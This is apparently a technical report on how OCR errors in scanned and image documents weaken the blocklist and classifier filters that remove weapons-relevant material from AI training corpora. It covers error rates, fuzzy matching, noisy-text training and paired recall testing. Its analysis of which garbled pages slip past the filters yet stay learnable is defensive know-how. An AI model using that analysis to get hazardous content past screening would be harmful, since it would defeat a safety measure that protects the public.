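- **Formatting marks.** A model may put asterisks around one word of a two-word name to show that it is bold.

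These mismatches usually recur throughout a document, so a manual's length gives little protection. CER often doesn't reveal them, because developers tend to remove formatting before they calculate it. The blocklist needs to be tested on the exact text the filter will receive.

### How classifiers perform on noisy text

Classifiers should tolerate OCR errors better than blocklists because they don't depend on any single word. How much better depends on the task, and the tasks in the published experiments range from sorting news stories by subject to identifying how two scientific terms are related.

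#### The claim about 40% noise

*How Much Noise in Text is too Much*, a 2007 study by Agarwal and colleagues, found that text classification still works with 40% noise, but the noise in that experiment wasn't from OCR. Researchers sometimes repeat the finding. Badamdorj and colleagues, for instance, cite it in support of their search system for OCR text.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a Naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from individual words, to sort Reuters news articles into the ten most common subjects. They trained it on clean articles, then added typing errors to the test articles by inserting, deleting, duplicating, swapping or replacing letters. The replacements came from neighbouring keys on a keyboard.

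*Training and Prediction Data Discrepancies* (2018) reports the surprising result that accuracy fell little or not at all when 40% of the words were misspelt. The 40% is a share of words, not characters. If words average six characters including the space, and each misspelt word has one character error, the CER is only about 7%.

The task was also easier than hazard screening. A news story about wheat has many words that point to wheat, so losing some of them matters little. A hazardous procedure may take up one paragraph of a harmless document and share most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology. Agarwal and colleagues also measured accuracy over all articles together, which gives the largest subjects the most weight. This measure would be misleading for hazard screening, because if only one document in 1,000 is hazardous, a filter that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

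The study is good evidence that scattered misspellings don't stop a classifier from recognising a document's general subject, but it provides no evidence about the effects of missing passages, scrambled columns or invented text.

#### BERT classifiers on simulated OCR errors

Jiang and colleagues tested a more modern model, SciBERT, on a harder task. SciBERT has a similar design to ModernBERT and was trained on 1.14 million scientific papers. It had to decide how two scientific terms in a sentence were related, for example whether one was part of the other.

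The team replaced some words in abstracts of AI papers with misreadings from the OCR dictionary, such as "syftcm" for "system" and "vord3" for "words". On average, the low-noise version had errors in about 18% of the text and the high-noise version in about 49%. The table gives F1 scores (0 to 100) for classifiers trained only on clean text.

| Dataset | Clean test | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
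| SemEval18 | 79.4 | 73.2 | 56.4 |
| SciERC | 79.5 | 75.2 | 60.1 |
| Both combined | 80.3 | 72.8 | 57.4 |

The losses were 4 to 7 points at low noise and 19 to 23 at high noise. A developer should expect modern OCR on difficult scans to be closer to the low-noise condition. On the Uruguayan archive described earlier, for instance, the median word error rate was 12% for MinerU2.5-Pro and 30% for Tesseract.

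Part of the reason is that a BERT model divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It may have learned a lot about the usual tokens for "disodium", but a misspelling such as "disodiurn" can split into fragments that rarely appeared together in its training data. The model can still use the surrounding words if enough of them are intact.

OCR errors will probably affect a hazard classifier that scores thousands of tokens at a time less than errors affected Jiang and colleagues' models, because it has more context than a single sentence provides. But it has to make fine distinctions, such as whether a passage gives general background or usable instructions, and these may depend on a few words that OCR has damaged. Jiang and colleagues put errors only in individual words, so their results don't cover lost paragraphs or tables.

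#### Large language models

Piryani and colleagues tested six open language models, with between 7 billion and about 140 billion parameters, on questions about old documents. Each model answered once with a corrected passage in its prompt and once with the raw OCR text. On the English passages, the errors affected three measures differently:

| Measure | What it checks | Relative fall with raw OCR text |
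|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Whether the answer is similar in meaning to the correct one | 2–5% |
| Contains | Whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the response | 8–15% |
| Exact match | Whether the response is identical to the correct answer | 16–24% |

The models largely kept the general meaning but often lost the exact name or number. A hazard classifier mostly needs the general meaning, so these results are encouraging for classifiers built on language models, including the small fine-tuned model that Anthropic chose. But classifying a page is a different task from answering a question, and the questions came from an automated process that sometimes made mistakes. The models tested date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

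A smaller test used 83 British Library passages that people had corrected by hand. The model Gemma 2 included the right answer in 58% of its responses when given the corrected text and in 46% when given the raw OCR text. This relative fall of about 20% is much larger than the model's 8% fall on the full English set, perhaps because the hand-corrected reference text was more reliable.

Piryani and colleagues also collect earlier results that are closer to blocklist matching. In one study, a search of OCR text missed 7% of the relevant documents. In another, the F1 score for finding names of people, places and organisations fell from 90% to 50% as the CER rose from 2% to 30%. Both results suggest that OCR errors damage exact names more than general meaning.

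As OCR errors increase, the blocklist in a two-stage filter will probably fail well before the classifier does. A developer who tests only the classifier on noisy text could find that it performs well and overlook most of the hazardous pages the filter misses.

### False alarms

OCR errors can also make a harmless page look hazardous. This is unlikely with long terms, because random mistakes would have to produce the whole string, but more likely with short codes. For example, the sample from O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist includes "S100A8", a protein whose name differs by one digit from that of the related protein S100A9. If OCR reads the 9 as an 8, a page that mentions S100A9 gains a false match.

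Invented text is probably a larger source of false alarms. A VLM that fills in a damaged line in a biology paper will tend to write plausible biology, which may include a listed term. Repetition can also add matches. If a harmless page mentions one listed term and the model repeats that line 50 times, a program that counts every occurrence will find 50 matches.

OCR errors also remove false alarms, because misspellings would break some of the blocklist's matches in harmless documents. O'Brien and colleagues' results imply that the blocklist flagged about 69% of the harmless documents in its larger test set, many of which were ordinary biology papers. OCR can therefore lower the blocklist's recall without changing its precision much, so stable precision doesn't show that the filter still works.

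The classifier's threshold probably determines which kind of mistake OCR errors make more common. Suppose garbled text leads a classifier to give a page an uncertain score of 0.3. The *Deep Ignorance* filter, with its threshold of 0.0105, would remove the page, while a filter with Anthropic's threshold of 0.939 would keep it. The two classifiers' scores aren't on a common scale, but uncertain scores will generally lead to false alarms when the threshold is very low and missed hazards when it is very high.

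Many documents can fall in this uncertain range. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the classifier removed about 5.0% of the final-stage documents at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.0% at 0.5. More than half of the documents removed at the lower threshold therefore scored between the two.

False alarms did relatively little harm to the model's general performance in these experiments. The strictest filter removed more than 8% of the documents, yet the model's average score on four general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%. I would therefore accept more false alarms on OCR text than on clean text, at least if scans are a small part of the corpus. The case for doing so is weaker for a science model that depends on old papers, because the false alarms would mostly remove material it needs.

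### Whether a model can learn from text that the filter missed

In a text-only corpus, poor OCR damages the text for both the filter and the model. The danger is a transcript too garbled for the filter to flag but still clear enough for the model to learn from.

Some OCR transcripts are almost certainly too garbled for a blocklist to catch but still clear enough for a model to learn from. If character errors are independent, a 15-character blocklist term has only a 21% chance of being transcribed correctly at a CER of 10%. The models in Piryani and colleagues' tests could still answer many questions from English passages with about that error rate. The passages were in the models' prompts, however, and answering from a prompt is easier than recalling content from training.

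Jiang and colleagues' experiments show that a model can learn from very noisy text. They trained some classifiers on the high-noise version and tested them on clean text:

| Dataset | Labelled examples | F1 after clean training | F1 after high-noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval18 | 1,562 | 79.4 | 64.8 |
| SciERC | 4,648 | 79.5 | 78.1 |
| Both combined | 6,210 | 80.3 | 77.1 |

Errors in about half of the text lowered scores by only 1 to 3 points on the two larger datasets and by nearly 15 points on the smallest, so more examples seem to compensate for noise. But SciBERT had already learned scientific English from clean papers, and its labels came from people who had read the clean text. It was also learning a general skill, whereas a hazard filter is meant to stop a model from learning particular facts.

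Some facts probably survive OCR errors better than others. A model could learn from a garbled manual that a procedure uses four salts, because many sentences mention or imply it. A quantity such as "1.44 g" appears only once or twice, and if OCR changes a digit, the rest of the text doesn't show the right value. A model could still learn that value from several copies of the same manual. If each copy has a 10% chance of a wrong digit, and the errors are independent, at least two of three copies will be right 97% of the time. Removing near-duplicates before training reduces the risk that a model learns the right value this way.

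The amount of text also matters. Training on 300 million tokens of biology text did not bring O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models level with the unfiltered one. At 700 tokens a page, that is more than 400,000 clean pages. A few thousand garbled pages would presumably have less effect on the same broad test. However, one readable page could be enough to teach a model a specific procedure, and a multiple-choice test might not detect it.

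A model trained on an image corpus learns from the original pixels, so OCR errors don't make a page any harder to learn from. If a page's transcript is too garbled to score, the model's developer should therefore treat the page as unscreened.

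## Preparing OCR text and adapting the classifier to it

OCR errors break blocklist terms, so a filter built for clean text can miss most of the hazardous pages in a set of poor scans. A developer can recover many of them by cleaning up transcripts before scoring and by training the classifier on text that contains OCR errors. The work between the OCR output and the final decision has six steps:

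1. Normalise the transcript so that each term has only one spelling.
2. Estimate the transcript's quality, and set aside pages that are too garbled to score.
3. Correct OCR errors, but keep the original transcript.
4. Search for blocklist terms, allowing for misspellings.
5. Score the text with a classifier trained on noisy transcripts.
6. Combine the scores from different parts of a document and decide what to remove.

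### Normalising symbols, markup and spacing

The software should apply the same rules to the transcript and the blocklist, or it will create new mismatches. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a conversion called NFKC that replaces many special characters with ordinary ones. It splits a joined "fi" into two letters and turns a subscript 2 into a normal 2. It also changes "Opal™" to "OpalTM", which matches the blocklist's odd spelling "opaltm" once it is converted to lower case.

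Other mismatches need their own rules:

| In the transcript | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `KH$_2$PO$_4$` | Remove LaTeX marks | KH2PO4 |
| `$1\beta$` or 1β | Spell out Greek letters | 1beta |
| "mono-" at the end of a line, then "potassium" | Join the two parts | monopotassium |
| `**sodium** chloride` | Remove formatting marks | sodium chloride |

NFKC also flattens superscripts, as Tesseract does, so the software should first rewrite a number such as 10⁶ as "10^6".

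Keeping two copies of each transcript helps. The classifier's copy keeps its punctuation and word spacing, with each table row written as a line, such as "monopotassium phosphate, amount: 0.24 g". The blocklist's copy has no spaces or hyphens, so a search can find a name even if OCR has run its words together, as in "sodiumchloride", or split it in two. Searching this copy suits only long terms, because short ones can appear by accident where words join. Without spaces, "his tone of voice" contains "histone", the name of a protein.

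*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes several tools for cleaning a public training dataset of about two trillion tokens, much of it from old books and newspapers. One of them, Segmentext, labels titles, tables, bibliographies and page headers from the text alone. A screening team could use these labels to move each header to the top of its page rather than delete it, since headers can indicate the subject.

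### Estimating quality without a correct copy

Nobody can transcribe a whole corpus by hand to calculate its character error rate (CER), but software can estimate how garbled a text is.

**OCRoscope** scores each document by running a language detector on the full text and then on every sequence of seven words. The detector usually identifies the language of the full text even if many words are wrong. A short sequence contains few clues, so OCR errors often lead the detector to choose another language or none.

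OCR quality = sequences assigned to the document's language ÷ all sequences

For a passage from a French newspaper of January 1793, the detector identified the full text as French with over 99% confidence but failed on 41% of the sequences, giving a quality score of 59%. The French National Library estimated 85%, but it counted words and covered the whole document. Langlais and colleagues chose an older language detector because it is more sensitive to errors in short text than its successor.

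**OCRerrcr** is a 400-million-parameter language model, trained on about 1,000 documents with hand-labelled mistakes, that marks words as likely errors. In one 37-word sentence it marked three words ("cer", "irom" and "tho"), which gives an estimated word error rate of 8%. It is more accurate than OCRoscope, especially when errors are few, but needs more compute. A developer could therefore run OCRoscope on everything and OCRerrcr only on documents with middling OCRoscope scores.

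Both tools may score accurate chemistry text too low. A correct list of salts and quantities contains few ordinary words, and OCRerrcr's training documents came from government and cultural collections, not laboratories. The developer should test both tools on accurate transcripts of harmless recipes before choosing a cut-off.

Neither tool uses the page image, so neither can detect a missing passage, and fluent invented text would get a high score. The checks on transcript length and number of text boxes described earlier are still necessary.

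### Dealing with unreadable pages

Langlais and colleagues list correction, manual review and exclusion as options for poor text. For a hazard filter, the best first response is usually to rerun the page through a different or stronger OCR model. If 5% of a million scans fail the quality check, rerunning those 50,000 pages would cost about $306 even at the GPT-4.1 price given earlier.

A stronger model may also output text that isn't on the page, so the developer can run two models on the page and compare their transcripts. If most of the text differs, the page is still unreadable.

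Excluding pages with garbled OCR text from a text-only corpus loses little, because that text is poor training material anyway. In an image corpus, excluding them may remove useful pages, but it is still the safer default.

Keeping the pages makes sense only if the collection is unlikely to contain anything hazardous, such as scans of novels or railway timetables. The expected number of hazardous pages left in the corpus is:

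hazardous pages kept = unreadable pages kept × share that are hazardous

If one in 10,000 unreadable pages is hazardous, keeping 50,000 of them leaves about five hazardous pages in the training data. A developer can estimate the hazardous share from pages that became readable on the second OCR attempt, although the pages that stayed unreadable may differ.

### Correcting OCR errors

Post-OCR correction repairs a transcript without going back to the image. In *Cleaning Dirty Books*, Kim, Pethe and colleagues (2021) built a corrector for English fiction. Libraries had scanned many of the novels more than once, so the team aligned the copies and found where they differed. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to pick the more likely sentence of each pair, and its choices matched human judgement on 85% of a test sample.

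The team used these pairs to train two models, one to mark wrong words and the other to rewrite them. With a confidence threshold of 0.95, the system fixed an average of 61.3 errors per book and introduced 9.6. These figures probably understate its performance, because Kim and colleagues counted a correction as right only if it matched the reference exactly.

The corrector sometimes substituted a plausible word that wasn't on the page. It changed "seck a home" to "find a home" instead of "seek a home", and rewrote a garbled "application" as "approbation". Its confidence in these changes was 0.51 and 0.40, so the threshold would have blocked both.

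Correcting OCR text with a language model is riskier for technical text, because the model corrects towards likely words and the names on a hazard blocklist are mostly unlikely ones. It could change "disodiurn phosphate" to "sodium phosphate", which reads well but doesn't match the term "disodium phosphate". Kim and colleagues tested only fiction, so their ratio of six fixes to one new error may not hold for chemistry.

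Mei and colleagues warn that correctors based on word frequency favour common words. Their program lists every known word within three edits of a suspected error, then ranks the candidates by spelling, context and frequency. It also checks the candidates against a list of biodiversity terms. A hazard-screening team could do the same with a list of chemical and biological names.

The program's first suggestion was right for 61% of the real errors it detected. When it wrongly flagged a correct word, it suggested a different word about 30% of the time, so a corrector can introduce an error into a name that OCR had read correctly.

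OCRonos, the tool used for Common Corpus, is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It can rejoin split words such as "unem ployment", and Langlais and colleagues describe it as generally faithful to the original. But on very damaged text, it may rewrite passages instead of correcting them, and it sometimes repeats words.

A hazard filter should score both the original and the corrected transcript and use the higher score. If the developer trains a model on the corrected text, the filter must run after correction, because the corrector may have turned a garbled procedure into a readable one.

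### Matching terms approximately

A program can allow for small misspellings when it searches for blocklist terms, instead of correcting the text. It reports a match if a string in the transcript is within a set number of edits of a term.

The earlier formula for exact matches extends to this case. If *d* is the number of wrong characters allowed in a term of *n* characters, then:

P(term found) = sum from i = 0 to d of C(n, i) × CERⁱ × (1 − CER)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

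For a 15-character term such as "sodium chloride", this gives:

| Wrong characters allowed | 2% CER | 5% CER | 10% CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 46% | 21% |
| 1 | 96% | 83% | 55% |
| 2 | Over 99% | 96% | 82% |

The benefit is even larger for a filter that requires two matches. If a document contains five such terms and the CER is 10%, allowing one wrong character per term raises the chance of at least two matches from 27% to 87%, and allowing two wrong characters raises it to over 99%.

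A limit of one edit would catch only a quarter of the misread words in the bird book that Mei and colleagues studied. A limit of two would catch 74%, and a limit of three 85%.

A higher limit also matches the names of other substances. "Disodium phosphite" is one edit from "disodium phosphate", and "trisodium phosphate" is two. Suppose 100 pages name disodium phosphate, and OCR misreads the name on 40 of them with errors like those in the bird book. Another 10 pages name disodium phosphite and 30 name trisodium phosphate, and OCR reads those names correctly.

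| Edits allowed | Correct matches | False matches | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 1 | 70 | 10 | 70% | 88% |
| 2 | 90 | 40 | 90% | 69% |

The number of edits allowed when matching a term should depend on the term's length. Short codes such as S100A8 need an exact match. A reasonable starting point is no edits for terms of up to 7 characters, one for terms of 8 to 12 and two for longer ones.

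Calculating the edit distance between every part of a transcript and thousands of terms would be slow. A program can instead cut each term into three pieces, search the transcript for exact copies of the pieces, and calculate the edit distance only where it finds one. This still finds any term with up to two edits, because two edits can damage at most two of the three pieces.

False matches do little harm if the blocklist only decides which pages go to the classifier. A developer could also skip the blocklist, which is the weakest part of the two-stage filter, and send every OCR transcript to the classifier, because classification takes only about a fifteenth of the GPU time of OCR. The threshold would then need new tests, because the classifier would also score many pages that the blocklist previously excluded.

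### Training the classifier on noisy text

A developer who has labelled clean documents can turn them into noisy training examples:

1. Render each document as page images in ordinary fonts and layouts.
2. Degrade the images to resemble the scans or photographs in the corpus.
3. Transcribe them with the same OCR methods the filter will use.
4. Give each transcript the label of its source document, and add it to the clean training set.

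*GlotOCR Bench* (2026), a test of OCR models on many writing systems, has a usable recipe for the second step. Its software warps the page by up to eight pixels and adds random noise. It then shrinks the image to 40–70% of its size, enlarges it again and saves it as a JPEG at a quality setting of 30 to 80.

*Augraphy* (2022) describes a software library for degrading document images. In a test on 15 clean documents, the damage lowered Tesseract's word accuracy by 52% on average and by up to 84%, though people could still read the pages. Damage this severe would suit only a collection of very poor scans, so the developer should adjust the settings until the error rates match those in the hand-transcribed sample.

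Rendering and transcribing the 198,184 training documents for the *Deep Ignorance* classifier would be cheap. If they averaged ten pages each, one pass with olmOCR 2 would cost about $330.

Mistakes in the labels are a bigger concern. If OCR loses the only hazardous paragraph in a document, the remaining harmless text is still labeled hazardous, so the software should check that the paragraph survived. Both hazardous and harmless documents need noisy versions, or the classifier may learn to treat noise as a sign of danger. All versions of a document must also be in the same set, either training or test.

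#### Evidence that it helps

In *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2021) measured the gain on real OCR output. They trained BERT, a small language model, to find three figures of speech in sentences from Chinese schoolchildren's essays. For the test, more than 20 people copied the sentences by hand and photographed the copies, which commercial OCR software then transcribed.

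Copying the training set by hand would have cost too much, so the team simulated OCR errors in three ways. One program replaced characters at random, with probabilities based on how often OCR confused them. Another made similar replacements where they would most affect the classifier. A third, trained on 40,000 pairs of correct and OCR transcripts, produced errors spanning several characters. In one real error of this kind, OCR turned a Chinese sentence meaning "The tortoise meditated" into one meaning "Jet black box".

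The full method also uses a stability loss, which penalises the classifier for giving different outputs for the clean and noisy versions of a sentence:

total loss = α × classification loss + (1 − α) × difference between the two outputs

Each round of training focuses on the noisy sentences whose representations in the model differ most from those of their clean versions. The table gives F1 scores on the noisier of the two OCR test sets, which had an error rate of 6.1%.

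| Task | Clean training only | Random edits added | Simulated OCR errors added | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 0.838 | 0.854 | 0.852 | 0.871 |
| Personification | 0.777 | 0.793 | 0.793 | 0.817 |
| Parallelism | 0.659 | 0.702 | 0.719 | 0.753 |

Simply adding simulated OCR errors worked little better than adding random edits, so much of the gain seems to come from the training procedure. A developer could try random edits first, since they don't require OCR.

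For a hazard filter, the change in recall matters most. Based on the reported recall, the full method found 135 of 156 metaphors instead of 124, and 35 of 48 parallelisms instead of 29. The number of personifications found stayed at 47 of 64, and only precision improved. These counts are small, and handwritten Chinese sentences are very different from scanned manuals. Scores on clean text also rose, by 0.016 to 0.031, so part of the improvement may have come from extra training rather than better tolerance of noise.

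In another test, Xu and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the text. On two of the tasks, F1 fell slowly until about 25% of the text was wrong and sharply above 30%. Training on noisy text is therefore unlikely to make the classifier work well on pages that have already failed the quality check.

#### Using real transcripts

A developer can also label real OCR text. Arnett, Jones and colleagues did this in *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) to build Celadon, a classifier that looks for discrimination and violence in historical documents. They first tried a classifier trained on web text, but it gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and overreacted to words such as "fear" and "army". A hazard classifier might similarly overreact to the capitalised warnings in an old manual.

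The team corrected the transcripts with OCRonos, had Llama 3.1 label two million samples, and trained Celadon on about 640,000 of them. The corrected text still contained some OCR errors. The team didn't compare Celadon with a version trained on clean text, so the study doesn't show how much the noisy text helped.

Real transcripts are a good source of harmless training examples because they contain the corpus's actual OCR errors. Few will come from hazardous pages, so the developer will probably still need rendered documents for hazardous examples.

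### Choosing what to score

A classifier can score one page, a chunk of fixed length or a whole document.

| Unit | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Page or image | Screenshots and single-page procedures | A procedure may continue on the next page |
| Chunk | Manuals and books | More chunks mean more chances of a false alarm |
| Whole document | Short articles and slide decks | One hazardous page may barely affect a long book's score |

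For long documents, overlapping chunks are usually best. If each chunk has 2,048 tokens and a new one starts every 1,024, any passage of up to 1,024 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk. A 40,960-token manual then has 39 chunks, compared with 20 without overlap, which roughly doubles the compute needed for classification. Scoring every chunk covers the middle of the document, which FinePDFs' method misses because it scores only the beginning and end.

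Slides should go to the classifier in groups, because one procedure may span several slides. A long deck can be split into overlapping groups of about ten. The software needs to record which image each line of text came from, so that a high score can be traced back to the right slides.

Taking the highest chunk score protects recall but causes more false alarms in long documents. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless chunks, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless document with *n* chunks is:

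P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With *f* at 0.1%, the chance is 2% for a document with 20 chunks, 10% for one with 100 and 39% for one with 500. The real figures are probably lower, because mistakes tend to cluster in the same documents. To bring the chance down to 2% for the 100-chunk document, the developer would have to raise the threshold until *f* fell to 0.02%, and the classifier would then miss more hazardous passages.

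A second, larger classifier can instead check the flagged chunks. Arnett and colleagues use Celadon as a first pass before Llama. Celadon labels 100,000 samples in five minutes on an H100, while Llama takes 3.4 hours. The second classifier needs its own test on OCR text, since Anthropic's filter got worse when the team added a second classifier.

### Choosing what to remove

The developer can remove a different unit from the one it scored. Removing the whole document, as the *Deep Ignorance* filter does, is sensible for a short paper or a manual on a dangerous subject, where other pages probably contain related details. For a 300-page general textbook with one flagged page, removing only that page and its two neighbours keeps the other 297. The developer should then score the remaining text again, in case part of a hazardous procedure remains.

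The developer should remove a flagged image and its caption together, because a caption that includes OCR text may still contain the procedure. Painting over the words would keep the picture, but the text detector may miss small labels and leave them readable.

Arnett and colleagues use milder measures for offensive text. They keep passages with low scores, add a content warning to those in the middle and have Llama rewrite the worst. A warning would not help with a weapons procedure, because the model would still learn the steps. Rewriting could preserve the harmless parts of a text document if the filter scored the new version, but the original page image would still have to be removed.

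## Testing the whole chain from image to filtering decision

Even after adapting a classifier to OCR text, a developer doesn't know what share of hazardous images the complete filter removes. Each stage misses some, and later stages can't recover them.

### Recall as a chain of probabilities

If a model trains on images, the filter catches a hazardous image only if the detector finds the text, the OCR method transcribes it well enough, and the classifier then flags the transcript.

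recall = P(text detected) × P(adequate transcript, given detection) × P(flagged, given an adequate transcript)

The developer should define "adequate" before the test. One possible rule is that the transcript must contain every step of the procedure and the name of every ingredient.

With invented figures of 0.80 for the detector, 0.90 for OCR and 0.95 for the classifier, the chain's recall is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68. Out of 1,000 hazardous images, the detector misses 200, OCR misreads 80 of the remaining 800, and the classifier misses 36 of the remaining 720, so the filter catches 684.

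The table shows how recall would change if the developer improved one stage and left the others alone.

| Stage improved | Recall if its misses halve | Recall if it makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (0.80) | 77.0% | 85.5% |
| Transcription (0.90) | 72.2% | 76.0% |
| Classification (0.95) | 70.2% | 72.0% |

Halving the detector's misses would help more than perfecting the classifier. Improving the weakest stage generally helps most, but a developer can't tell which stage is weakest without measuring all three.

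Each stage's probability has to come from tests on hazardous images, or harmless stand-ins, that got through the earlier stages. A classifier's recall on clean text is usually too high to use here. A detector's average over all web images may also be too high, because large print on posters is easier to find than small labels on a slide. For PDFs, the router's probability replaces the detector's, and a blocklist that runs before the classifier adds a fourth probability.

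The product can slightly understate recall, because a classifier sometimes flags a poor transcript. If it flagged 30% of the 80 spoiled transcripts, the filter would catch 708 images instead of 684. Excluding pages that fail a quality check would remove more images.

### Counting leaks in a text-only corpus

Since an untranscribed page never reaches a text-only model, the leak consists only of pages that OCR transcribes and the classifier then passes:

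leak rate = P(transcribed) × P(not flagged, given transcription)

In the invented example, 316 of the 1,000 hazardous images would reach a model trained on images. A model trained on the transcripts would receive only the 36 adequate transcripts that the classifier missed and any of the 80 poor ones that the filter kept.

Better detection therefore has opposite effects on the two corpora. If the detector found 95% of the images instead of 80%, the number reaching the image model would fall from 316 to 188, but the number of adequate transcripts reaching the text model would rise from 36 to about 43. A developer with a text-only corpus should report the number of leaked pages as well as recall, and concentrate on the classifier.

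### A paired test

Multiplying separate estimates gives only a rough answer, and OCR error rates are a poor guide to the final decision. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same questions presented as text and as images. Across models and tasks, the correlation between word error rate and accuracy on the images was only 0.238. The researchers suggest that errors in a few important words may matter more than the total number of errors.

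A paired test measures the filtering decision directly by scoring each document once as clean text and once as an image. It can use a harmless subject, such as medicine or buffer recipes, with a classifier trained on that subject in the same way as the hazard classifier. Testing on a harmless subject shows how much the image stages reduce recall, but not how well the real classifier recognises weapons-relevant text.

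1. Collect about 500 documents that contain a procedure in the chosen subject and 500 similar ones that don't. Leave out anything from the classifier's training data.
2. Score the clean text and record each decision.
3. Turn every document into a scan, a slide and a screenshot.
4. Run the complete chain on each image, with the image sizes, thresholds and rules for failed pages that the developer uses on its corpus.
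5. Compare the two decisions on each document, and keep the output of every stage.

If the developer shortens a long document to fit on one slide, the clean version must be the same shortened text. Otherwise, the comparison will count words that were never on the slide as OCR errors. Screenshots should include the usual menus and buttons.

When the filter flags a document as text but misses it as an image, the saved outputs can help explain why. The developer can replace one stage's output with a correct version, such as text boxes drawn by a person, and rerun the later stages. If the filter now flags the document, correcting that stage is enough to fix the mistake.

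In *Exploring AI-based System Design for Pixel-level Protected Health Information Detection*, Truong, Baltruschat and colleagues (2025) at the drug company Bayer tested a similar chain that looks for patient details printed on medical scans. The chain finds text, transcribes it and analyses it. They tried four combinations of three models on 1,000 images, 850 of which contained patient details. Separate vision and language models gave the best balance of performance, speed and cost. The team then checked the best arrangement on 200 held-back images that were more realistic. A hazard-screening team should also check its chosen arrangement on held-back images, because settings chosen on a test set tend to perform better on that set than elsewhere.

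Reading a sample of flagged documents can't replace this test, because it doesn't reveal hazardous documents that the filter missed. Chen and colleagues read such a sample and found that the documents matched the content they wanted to remove.

### How many documents the test needs

Suppose the test includes 300 documents that the filter should flag. It flags 285 of them (95%) as clean text and 270 (90%) as scans:

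| | Flagged as a scan | Missed as a scan |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged as text** | 264 | 21 |
| **Missed as text** | 6 | 9 |

Only the 27 documents whose decision changed provide evidence of a difference. If scanning had no overall effect, about as many documents would change in one direction as in the other. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, compares the two counts:

(lost − gained)² ÷ (lost + gained) = (21 − 6)² ÷ (21 + 6) ≈ 8.3

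A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so this loss is probably real. With 100 documents and the same percentages, the filter would lose seven and gain two, for a value of 2.8. Recall would still fall by five points, but chance could easily explain the drop.

The number of documents needed depends on how many decisions change. If *s* is the share that change and *d* is the loss to be detected, a test with an 80% chance of finding the loss needs about this many:

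n = [1.96 × √s + 0.84 × √(s − d²)]² ÷ d²

For a five-point loss, this gives:

| Flagged as text but missed as an image | Missed as text but flagged as an image | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 155 |
| 7% | 2% | 280 |
| 10% | 5% | 470 |

These numbers cover only documents that the filter should flag, which is why the test method above starts with 500. The scan, slide and screenshot tests can use the same 500. Without pairing, a developer would need about 435 documents in each of two groups to distinguish 95% from 90%. Checking whether false alarms have changed requires a separate comparison, using the documents that don't contain a procedure.

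### Why simulated scans can give the wrong answer

Test images made by adding blur and a few marks may be much easier to read than pages from a real archive. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) warns that models that handle artificial noise well often fail badly on real historical damage. Its case study is *The Weekly Advocate*, a newspaper with varied layouts and typefaces.

Bondarenko and Nikitin (2026), in *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both*, describe a system they entered in a competition to answer numerical questions about PDFs. It did well on the clean practice files, but the test files were low-resolution page images with a watermark, and the system came 149th out of 163. They later tried to reproduce the problem by converting the practice files to greyscale images at 72 dots per inch, with a similar watermark. The table gives the share of correct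 answers.

| Files | Read by Tesseract | Read by a VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scans of the practice files | 24.4% | 75.6% |
| Files in the actual test | 2.5% | 17.6% |

The score was 82.5% on the original practice files, which needed no OCR. A developer who had tested only the simulated scans would have expected the VLM to lower the score by about seven points. In the real test, its score was 65 points lower than on the clean files.

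The scans don't explain all of that. The test documents were also longer, with about four times as many blocks of text, and their labels followed no predictable pattern. But the winning team scored 85% on the same files, so the pages were readable. The competition also required exact numbers, while a hazard classifier should tolerate more mistakes.

Counting very common words, such as "the" and "of", would have shown that the simulation was too clean. Bondarenko and Nikitin found that these made up 35% of the words in Tesseract's output for a typical clean document, 24% for a simulated scan and 15% for a test file. A developer can make the same comparison with real scans from its corpus and increase the simulated damage until the shares are similar.

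Artificial test images can also be harder to read than real documents. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, models often did better on ordinary PDF pages than on plain, software-rendered black text on a white background. Changing only the font moved accuracy by up to 47 points, and imitation handwriting gave the worst results. The PDF pages were clean, so this finding doesn't contradict the evidence on damaged scans, but it is a reason to copy the fonts and layouts of real documents.

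Adding random errors directly to text, without making an image, tends to exaggerate how much recognition errors harm classification. In *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, Repushko and Chepel (2026) compared software transcripts of 373 Greek papyri with artificial versions that had the same character error rate. Classifiers that sorted the papyri by type averaged an F1 score of 0.82 on the real transcripts and 0.50 on the artificial ones. The researchers say this is probably because real errors cluster, as discussed earlier.

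#### Printing and photographing the pages

The most realistic way to make paired images is to print the documents and then scan or photograph them. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real5-OmniDocBench* with all 1,355 pages of one version of OmniDocBench. They scanned the printed pages and photographed them bent, tilted or badly lit. They also photographed pages displayed on screens. The correct text was the same in every condition, so differences in OCR accuracy between conditions came from how the pages were captured.

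PP-StructureV3, a pipeline, scored 84.7 on scans but 38.0 on tilted photos, while PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 fell only from 94.7 to 92.7. Baidu makes both systems and employs the researchers, so a developer should confirm the ranking on its own pages. The researchers also replaced photos with unreadable text, so even this benchmark leaves out the worst images.

The way people damage and photograph the pages matters too. To make Wild-OmniDocBench, researchers folded and crumpled printed pages, used dim or uneven light, and photographed pages shown on monitors and phones (*Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training*, 2026). According to the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report*, Xiaomi's model scored 95.2 on Cui and colleagues' images and 87.9 on Wild-OmniDocBench.

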